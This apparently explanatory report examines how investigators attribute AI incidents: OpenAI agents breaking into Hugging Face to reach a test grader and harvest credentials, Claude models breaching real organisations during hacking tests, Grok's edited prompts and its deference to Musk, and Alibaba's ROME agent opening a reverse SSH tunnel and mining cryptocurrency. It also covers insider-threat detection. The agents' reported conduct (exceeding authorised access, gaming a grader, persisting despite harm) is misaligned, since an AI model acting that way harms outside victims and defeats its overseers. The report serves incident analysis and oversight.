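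An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
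| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), combines the two. It still names looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that many agents were still attacking days after they had the right flag, because of the grader. This effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had got its answer.

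The explanation based on the grader seems stronger, since it explains why agents kept attacking after they had the answer. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this motive from its own servers, because a dataset of past solutions may also show how a grader treated them. An agent would download the same files whether it was looking for the solutions or for information about the grader. The disagreement about motive doesn't change the conclusion about who carried out the attack, and none of the accounts includes a human order.

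The evidence suggests that the behavior came from training that went wrong, together with a test in which the agents had no acceptable way to give up. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs are impossible to break in the specified way. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. However, the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigators had agreed not to cover it.

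### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

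Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a batch. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that batch. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had held the record for about seven months without noticing the incident.

Anthropic knew who had carried out these break-ins because it found them by searching its own models' transcripts for victims. Hugging Face had to work back from a damaged system to find its attacker. But the transcripts did not settle why the models had done it. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up. On August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration and announced a deeper analysis.

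A misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it continued when the targets began to look real. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the three models did not all respond the same way at that point, so the set-up cannot have been the whole explanation. In its September account, Anthropic identified both biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning that a model persisted despite likely harm.

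Under the revised account, the model needs fixing as well as the sandbox. The revision also suggests that a sound explanation can take months. Anthropic had the transcripts and the model, and no human suspect to consider, yet its account of the cause still changed after about two months. A government facing a possible coup would have to act on an explanation much closer to the July version.

### Responsibility without an order

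Some critics think that calling the agents rogue, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* does, understates the developer's responsibility. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Lemieux and Abouzeid make a similar complaint about "misalignment", which they call the developer's word, because it draws attention to the model and away from the organisations that also failed.

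Plenty of evidence supports them. People at OpenAI built the environment, set tasks that were partly impossible, trained the model to persist and let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI's follow-up work also suggests that precautions it omitted could have helped. Using the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company also had a system for monitoring reasoning traces but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

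Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped. A commenter replied that prosecutors were able to prove intent in the Morris case, but that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the commenter thought the law was not designed for.

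The best reply to the critics is that "no human directed it" means nobody ordered the attack, not that nobody is to blame. A company can be negligent without wanting the result. But OpenAI's mistakes don't explain everything the agents did, including why agents in the same environment behaved differently. The agents' instructions ruled out the attack, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds before joining in. A few refused, one of them writing that the break-in was "clearly unethical. We won't."

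Negligence and a hidden order can leave an investigator with the same traces. An executive who secretly wanted the attack would also have switched off safeguards, ignored an alert and let the test run on. Developers routinely loosen safeguards for tests like this one, so loosened safeguards are about as likely under either explanation. The agents' original instructions are far more useful evidence, but outsiders saw them only because OpenAI cooperated. Schneier on Security remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The American government would then have had little reason to believe the operator's claim that nobody had ordered it.

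### A test score and political control

The agents were trying to pass a test, and their actions reflected that goal. They took little that a spy or a blackmailer would value. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. A system seeking political control would have more reason to hide from people, choose its targets for their influence and wait. It might not leave traces like those that led back to OpenAI. The investigators' remit did not include whether these agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

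The case is also an incomplete example of loss of control. The agents acted outside what anyone had authorised, and they regained administrator access to Artifactory after OpenAI had repaired it. On July 19, agents running on another internal model used keys that earlier agents had left behind. But OpenAI succeeded in shutting the tests down when it decided to. For most of the period, it had not tried to stop the agents because it had not noticed what they were doing. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of losing control.

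As far as is known, no one tried to frame somebody else either. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20 and announced this the next day, although doing so considerably damaged its reputation. If its leaders had been using the agents to seize power, they would have controlled the same transcripts, and Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal using a jailbroken model.

Two thirds of the agents in the sample of 100 sought credentials or infrastructure that might be useful later, and all they ultimately needed was a passing grade. This finding is relevant to a more political case because it supports the Institute for Security and Technology's judgment that agents may take resources just to finish their task.

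## Changes in Grok's behaviour at xAI in 2025

Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured Musk or pushed a political line in public. xAI blamed the first two episodes on unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, and the third on the model's own reasoning. Unlike Hugging Face, which had to find out whose agents had attacked it, everyone knew whose model Grok was, and the dispute was over whether anyone at xAI had meant it to behave as it did. Nobody was seizing power, but a few lines of text were enough to change how Grok answered questions on Musk's social network X.

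Those lines belonged to the *system prompt*, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anyone with access can edit a system prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights, takes much longer and leaves no sentence in the model that an investigator could read.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users asked the new Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation. In its reasoning trace, Grok mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. Reporters reproduced this once before the answers returned to normal, according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025). VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits a user called Wyatt Walls with screenshots of the instruction, which read "ignore all sources that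 mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Grok did not always follow the instruction. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, it revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction after users complained, and Euronews independently confirmed that it was gone.

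The screenshots, the trace and the admission leave little doubt that a person wrote the instruction. The public had only Babuschkin's word for who wrote it and why. Musk benefited, but that doesn't show he ordered it, because an employee could have guessed what he would like. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes Grok as already "rebelling" against Musk and Trump before the edit, so an employee eager to please him would have had the same motive as an annoyed executive.

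### May: "white genocide"

On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about other things. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* quotes xAI's statement from the next day, which said that at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

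The public could see the dated replies and xAI's statement, but not the edited text. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI did not disclose who made the change or how. Grok claimed that its instructions were to "accept the narrative" as real and work it into unrelated answers, but chatbots often invent such details. xAI then published its prompts on GitHub without any earlier versions, so the South Africa text never appeared there, as a commenter complained under isaacfrond's *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that week, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

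A deliberate edit seems very likely, because it is hard to see how else one subject would start appearing under unrelated posts on a particular morning. It is much less certain that the edit was unauthorised. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers. Someone senior enough to approve such a change could also disown it afterwards. xAI had the access records, which might settle whether the edit was authorised.

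### July: looking up Musk's opinion

When xAI released Grok 4 in July, users noticed that it sometimes consulted Musk's posts before giving an opinion. One reasoning trace, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for his posts on the subject. They returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". The searches are better evidence than the reasoning around them, because there is no doubt that they ran.

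Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain them. When asked, Grok printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt told Grok to find sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also allowed Grok to reveal these instructions to anyone who asked, which Willison took as a sign that xAI was not hiding anything. However, both texts came from Grok, so an investigator who suspected xAI would want copies from another source.

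Willison's best guess was that the behaviour came from a chain of reasoning:

1. The prompt identifies the model as Grok 4, built by xAI.
2. The model has learned that Musk owns xAI.
3. A user asks for its opinion, and it reasons that it has none of its own.
4. It looks for opinions that Grok or its owner has already expressed.

Two observations support this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". A simple rule to follow Musk would not predict either result. But the evidence is thin, since Grok's answers vary from run to run and Willison tried the second wording only once. Willison knew of three cases in which Grok had searched for Musk's views and one in which it hadn't. People reported all four because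 they found them interesting, so the cases don't show how often Grok searched for Musk's views.

On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model looked up what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company" (Willison, 2025). Willison had published his explanation four days earlier, so xAI's statement may not be independent support for it. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis", and another telling it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. These changes don't show that the original prompt caused the behaviour, because an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training.

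If xAI was right, this was a mild case of accidental loyalty. Nothing suggests that Grok was trying to increase Musk's power. The behaviour would be less accidental if xAI's training had rewarded agreement with Musk, but the public evidence does not show whether it did.

### Telling an edited instruction from a trained disposition

xAI could look at its edit history and training records. Outsiders had to work mostly from Grok's behaviour, but the three episodes suggest four tests they could use.

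| Test | What an edited instruction predicts | What a trained disposition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare dated versions of the prompt | A relevant line comes and goes with the behaviour | The behaviour continues under different prompts |
| Remove the prompt and repeat | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues, perhaps less often |
| Substitute another person's name | The behaviour follows the name in the instruction | The behaviour stays with one person, or with whoever owns the model |
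| Compare the behaviour's start with the change log | It starts soon after an edit | It starts with a new model |

Comparing dated versions of a system prompt can establish which words changed and roughly when, but only if the record is complete. Shortly before Grok 4's release, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI partly blamed a passage in the prompt beginning "You tell it like it is". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that this passage was missing from the published history. Anyone who compared only the published versions would therefore have ruled out the prompt as a cause, even though xAI itself partly blamed it.

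Copies of Grok's prompts kept by outsiders can help show what changed. phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, saved a copy more than two weeks before the May edit. But that copy appears to come from the chat assistant, while the edit was to the bot on X, and Grok's products did not all use the same prompt. On July 11, Grok 4's prompt still allowed "politically incorrect" claims, although xAI had removed that line from Grok 3's. Even a perfect comparison of prompts wouldn't show who had asked for a change. A line about media bias could come from an engineer who believes it or from an owner who wants friendlier answers.

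**Removing the prompt.** The New York Times ran a version of this test, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which other companies' software uses, with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. They had moved about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes. A business version called "Unprompted Grok" gave more neutral answers.

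This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant. The best evidence of intent is what Musk said in June. After Grok said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the July 6 prompt, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Some other answers moved left, which suggests that whoever wrote the prompts had less control over the results than they wanted.

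In the July case, an investigator who removed the whole prompt and saw the searches stop might wrongly conclude that the prompt had contained a hidden order to consult Musk. On Willison's hypothesis, the searches depend partly on the line "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", so removing that line could be enough to stop them. Deleting one line at a time would avoid this mistake.

It is also hard to know when the prompt is gone. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in 479 American election contests, three times each. When the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (林, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 2026). Every Grok request also carried about 1,240 tokens, perhaps 900 words, that the researchers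 had not written and could neither see nor remove, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Parikh then turned off web search in a sample of 30 contests. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, but Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights" and that Grok's depended on what it searched for. The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, but Grok's search terms could themselves come from its weights or the hidden text. The follow-up also gave the models the candidates' names, unlike the original test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of turning off search.

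In the July case, an investigator could change the first line of the prompt to name another company as Grok's maker. If Grok then looked up that company's owner, the habit would apply to any owner, as Willison supposed. If it still looked up Musk, the habit might be specific to Musk, or Grok might have learned in training that xAI built it.

Testers can also change the names in their questions. *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (Novak, 2026) describes a period when Grok called Musk smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Asking Grok the same questions about other billionaires would show whether it flattered rich men generally, but not whether anyone had planted a preference for Musk. Audits for hidden loyalties use this method with many names.

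**Onset timing.** A match between an edit and a change in behaviour is worth more when edits are rare. The Decoder's account puts new prompts on July 6, 11 and 15. Of the ten days from July 6 to 15, five were either the day of a change or the day after one, so behaviour starting on a random day had a 50% chance of matching. If a guilty edit always takes effect by the next day, the likelihood ratio in favour of an edit is

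1 / 0.5 = 2

With only one edit in sixty days, a chance match would have a probability of 2/60, and the ratio would be 30. Exact times can give stronger evidence. In May, the replies on X were public and timestamped, so anyone could look for the first strange one. But the stated time of the edit, 3:15 "PST", was ambiguous because California was on daylight time. Taken literally, it meant 4:15 on local clocks. A strange reply at 3:40 local time would therefore have come before the edit if "PST" was meant literally, and after it if "PST" just meant local time.

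The timing in July slightly favours training as the explanation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the instruction about biased media on July 8, and users reported the Musk searches around July 10, after Grok 4 came out. But Grok 4 had its own prompt, so the model and the prompt changed together. Running each model with the other's prompt would separate their effects. Web content can also change Grok's behaviour when xAI changes nothing. xAI said that when users asked Grok for its surname, its searches found the "MechaHitler" meme and it repeated the name.

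### Accidental loyalty as cover

The innocent explanation for Grok's behaviour in July, that the model reasoned from knowing who owned it, is probably right. An owner who had secretly trained a model to be loyal could give the same explanation and cite Grok as a credible precedent.

The excuse that a model's loyalty to its owner is accidental becomes more plausible as accidental loyalty becomes more common. Suppose that tests find favouritism towards the owner in 90% of models with a planted loyalty. The likelihood ratio is 30 if they also find it in 3% of other models, but only 2 if they find it in 45%, in which case a positive result is only weak evidence against the owner.

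An investigator would then need details that are harder to explain innocently, such as whom the model favours and whether it hides its loyalty. There is a lot of text about Musk, so a model has many chances to learn that he matters to Grok. A model that favoured an obscure security manager would be much more suspicious. Any user could also open Grok's trace and see the searches, whereas a loyalty that appears only after a password, or disappears during audits, looks designed. But a culprit who understood this might choose a crude, visible loyalty to a famous owner because it would pass for an accident.

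People's response to discovering the loyalty is also informative. xAI responded within days, which an honest company would do but a guilty one might do too, since adding a line to the prompt is easy and leaves any loyalty in the weights. An executive might also discover an accidental loyalty and decide to keep it. The training records would then contain no sign of tampering, and the evidence of intent would be in messages about who knew and what they decided.

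A company that blames an employee, by contrast, admits that a person was responsible and denies only that anyone senior gave the order. xAI blamed an employee in February, and its May statement implied something similar. That explanation may have been true both times. A leader planning a power grab could use the two kinds of excuse together, one for changes to the prompt and the other for changes to the weights.

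### What xAI promised and what it did

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change", as IT-Online reported. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and to monitor Grok's answers constantly.

xAI largely kept the first promise for a while. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI regularly released the prompts for several Grok products. Of the other seven developers compared, only Anthropic published any prompts, and those covered its apps but not its API. But xAI's collection was never complete. It lacked the passage from July, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes other prompts that leaked through Grok's website, including one for a persona meant to convince users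 of conspiracy theories. These personas don't appear in the institute's list of what xAI had published.

Publication then seems to have stalled. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing from around May 2026, gives the last update as six months earlier and rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". In July 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, published the code and prompts of its programming agent, Grok Build. According to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the main prompt contained no instruction to keep it secret, but the prompts for its subordinate agents included an instruction not to reveal their contents to users. The company had also turned off a controversial upload feature with a switch on its own servers, so published code may not determine what a program does.

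The hidden text that Convovo found in October is a more direct problem for the promise of openness. SpaceXAI did not respond to TechCrunch's questions in time for its report. The records of the promised review of prompt changes are inside the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review would stop an employee from changing the prompt at three in the morning, or whether it applies to Musk.

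## Insider investigations at ByteDance, Alibaba and OpenAI

The dispute at xAI was over who had shaped Grok's behaviour and whether they meant to, but staff at ByteDance and Alibaba first had to work out whether anyone had done anything. Trouble in a training system can come from a bug, a dishonest employee, an outside hacker or the model itself, and the first guess can easily be wrong. A company that suspected an insider of preparing a power grab would probably start with the methods security teams already use against dishonest employees, so it matters how well those methods work and how AI agents affect them.

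### Failed training runs at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). A message on the social network WeChat had earlier claimed that destructive code affected over 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). ByteDance said the claimed losses were grossly exaggerated and the tampering had affected only one research project.

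The company then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern altered code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the intern repeatedly denied involvement. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that ByteDance sued because the intern would not acknowledge how serious the conduct was. These are different positions, since someone who plays down an act has more or less admitted to it. A Beijing court agreed to hear the case, but that doesn't show that the allegations are true.

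The intern's colleagues seem to have mistaken the tampering for technical trouble at first. Anonymous accusers wrote online that colleagues' experiments had kept failing for about two months without an obvious cause. They alleged that the intern had changed the data-loading code and the random seeds, the numbers that make a training run repeatable, then attended colleagues' troubleshooting meetings and changed the code again in response to their ideas. ByteDance confirmed the interference but not these details.

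If the accusers are right, colleagues understandably suspected a bug, because a changed random seed looks like carelessness. The adaptation would have been a better clue. An ordinary bug wouldn't respond to what people say in a meeting, so if a fault changes each time people discuss how to fix it, someone or something is following the discussion. An investigator could test this by describing a planned fix to only half the group and watching whether the fault changes.

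ByteDance has not said publicly which records identified the intern. The accusers mention records and audits, and the allegation that code was altered suggests the code's change history was important. A change history shows which account saved each change and when. To connect the account to a person, investigators would also need evidence that nobody else was using the account.

This case is unusually close to the deliberate tampering that could create a secret loyalty. However, sabotage makes training go worse, so people look for a cause, whereas someone planting a loyalty would want training to go well and might leave no failed runs to investigate.

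### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

Alibaba's staff made the opposite mistake. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how they trained ROME, an agent that writes software, by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident, caused by badly configured network rules or a break-in from outside.

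But the violations kept returning, across several training runs and with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared two sets of records:

1. They took the times of the firewall's alerts.
2. They looked up what the training system had been doing at those times.
3. They found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was using tools and running code.
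4. They read the model's logs for those episodes and found that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

How much the matching times prove depends on how busy the servers were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server runs the agent's code 20% of the time. The chance that ten unrelated alerts would all fall in those periods is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

If many episodes run side by side, so that some agent is running code 99% of the time, the chance is

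0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

and ten matches mean almost nothing. So the logs of particular episodes are the more important evidence, because they show the actions that produced the traffic.

In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This is a connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside computer send commands back through it, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks. The team concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of training an agent to use tools.

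The firewall records are fairly independent evidence, since they came from a managed cloud service and not from the agent or its training software. To keep training consistent with later use, the team had also built a proxy, a program that intercepts every request from the agent's sandbox to the model, including the full history of the task so far. A log kept at the proxy would also be useful to an investigator, because it would be outside the sandbox.

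Human involvement is unlikely here but possible. Somebody could have hidden an instruction to mine cryptocurrency in a file the agent read. Alibaba's team knew this could happen, because it later planted hostile instructions in code repositories and tool descriptions to produce safety training data. An investigator could read everything the agent had opened before its first suspicious command, and try to find out who controlled the outside address and where any mined coins went. If the coins had gone to an engineer's wallet, that engineer would become the main suspect.

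If Alibaba had acted on its first impression and suspended a network engineer or changed every password, the mining could have resumed with the next training run.

### How companies look for malicious insiders

Companies that worry about dishonest staff monitor people as well as machines, which were all that Alibaba's firewall monitored. Much of the standard advice on insider threats comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends *separation of duties*, meaning that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. At an AI company, an engineer who changes the training code would need someone else to approve the change. The guide also recommends *least privilege*, giving each person only the access their job requires.

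Both measures make a crime harder and an investigation easier. If only six people can change the training code, investigators have six people to interview, and if every change needs two of them, a culprit needs an accomplice, a careless reviewer or a stolen account. The guide also tells companies to log and audit what employees do online and to take extra care with system administrators, who may be able to alter the logs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) adds that companies should correlate information about an employee. A login at midnight means little by itself but is more suspicious if the same person has just copied many files and been refused a promotion.

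Some of that information comes only from colleagues, who may know about a grudge or notice odd questions that leave no trace in a log. This is one reason to train all employees in security, which is the first item on the 2005 list. The Software Engineering Institute's later *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* also discusses privacy and civil liberties, which a company has to consider when it collects this much information about staff, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

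Automated detection usually starts from a baseline, a model of each user's normal behaviour. The system learns when someone logs in and which machines, files, websites and email they use, then raises an alert when their behaviour departs from this. The method in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) learns only from records without malicious activity, so it doesn't need an example of every possible crime. But if someone is already acting dishonestly while the system is learning, that behaviour may become part of the baseline.

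Researchers often test detectors on a synthetic dataset from Carnegie Mellon that imitates the logs of a company with 1,000 employees over 17 months. A widely used version contains 70 malicious insiders. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared several methods on it:

| Method | Insiders found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model of short sequences of events | 100% | 12,000 |
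| Separate baselines for each user or machine | 89% | 291 |
| Signals combined through a graph | 47% | 5.4 |
| Signals combined by the noisy-OR rule | 46% | 1.5 |

The noisy-OR rule treats each signal as a separate chance that something is wrong. In its standard form, the combined score is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three signals of 0.3 each therefore combine to 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. Like multiplying likelihood ratios, this assumes the signals are independent, but one late night at the office could easily produce all three.

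The test period, which follows a month of learning, lasts roughly 480 days. Over that period, separate baselines would produce about 140,000 false alarms and find 62 insiders, or more than 2,200 false alarms for each insider found. The noisy-OR rule would produce about 720 false alarms and find 32 insiders, or about 22 for each. Most security teams would choose the noisy-OR rule, although it misses more than half of the insiders.

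*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a similar improvement on the same data, from about 80 false alarms a day to 6. Another method in the paper raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost nobody. The paper calls the dataset real, but it is synthetic, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in a real company.

There is reason to doubt that it would. *Dynamic Reasoning* also tested its methods on 1.05 billion real login events, recorded over 58 days, that included known traces of a red team (people staging an attack with permission). None of the main methods found any red-team cases within 100 false alarms a day. With an extra signal from a neural network, one alert identified a red-team account and covered 19 of the 169 cases, at 7.5 false alarms a day.

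Language models can also read the logs, but their results vary widely. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines how many threats a detector catches with how often its alerts are right. But on ordinary background activity, DeepSeek's false-positive rate was 2.1% and Llama's was 81.3%. DeepSeek referred three people for investigation, while Llama referred 41.

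### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector flags mostly innocent people, because malicious insiders are rare. If five of a company's 5,000 staff are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent people and four or five malicious ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
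| Honest | about 50 | about 4,945 | 4,995 |

The share of alarms that are right is

4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

The signal is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%). But the prior odds are only 5 to 4,995, or about 1 to 1,000, so multiplying by 90 gives odds of about 1 to 11. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in a paper from 2000, which *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites.

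Wrongly flagging fewer honest staff would improve the detector's alarms much more than catching more insiders. If the detector caught all five insiders, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90% of insiders but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest staff, about 47% would be correct.

Test data can hide the problem if it has too large a share of malicious employees. In Carnegie Mellon's synthetic company, 7% of employees are malicious, compared with 0.1% in the example. The same detector would correctly flag 63 people there and wrongly flag about 9, so 87% of its alarms would be right. Accuracy can also be misleading when malicious cases are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) points out that its test set has 381 normal logs and 4 malicious ones, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of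 the time.

An alarm therefore justifies a closer look at an employee but is a poor reason to fire them. Suppose investigators run a second check on everyone flagged, such as comparing their file access with the projects their manager assigned. If this check implicates 80% of the malicious employees and 4% of the honest ones, an average of 3.6 malicious and 2 honest people remain, and the chance that a given one of them is malicious rises to 64%. This calculation assumes that the 4% rate holds among honest people the first detector has already flagged. It may not, because an engineer who has just changed projects may look suspicious on both checks for the same innocent reason.

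### The recording device at OpenAI

A current investigation at OpenAI began after staff found an audio recorder on September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. On October 9, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom the company has since fired.

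The engineer faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, and no court has ruled on it yet. Officials suspect espionage, and the charge does not involve tampering with a model. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

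The room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there. According to the complaint, other cameras showed the engineer, who had no authority to use the room, near it about six times in September. This is weak evidence by itself, because people walk past rooms in their own office building. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it recorded the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. This is much stronger evidence, because few people who didn't know about the recorder would have a reason to look there. The complaint also describes an unattended bag containing the engineer's wallet, identification and another recorder.

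The evidence about purpose is more ambiguous. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and was days away from leaving for Saudi Arabia. The defence replied that the engineer's family had bought tickets for a parental leave trip more than two weeks before the bug was allegedly installed, and planned to come back. The early purchase is consistent with an innocent trip, but also with a plan to make the recordings and then leave. Prosecutors have not stated what the recordings were for.

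On November 24 a judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Investigators had a suspect within nine days of finding the device, but after eight weeks they still had not charged anyone with spying. Identifying the actor again took less time than explaining the motive, even though this suspect was a person whom investigators could question and whose messages and travel records they could read.

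OpenAI said it used its own models to study the recorder and trace it to an employee. Using the models this way seems reasonable when nobody suspects them.

### When an agent uses an employee's login

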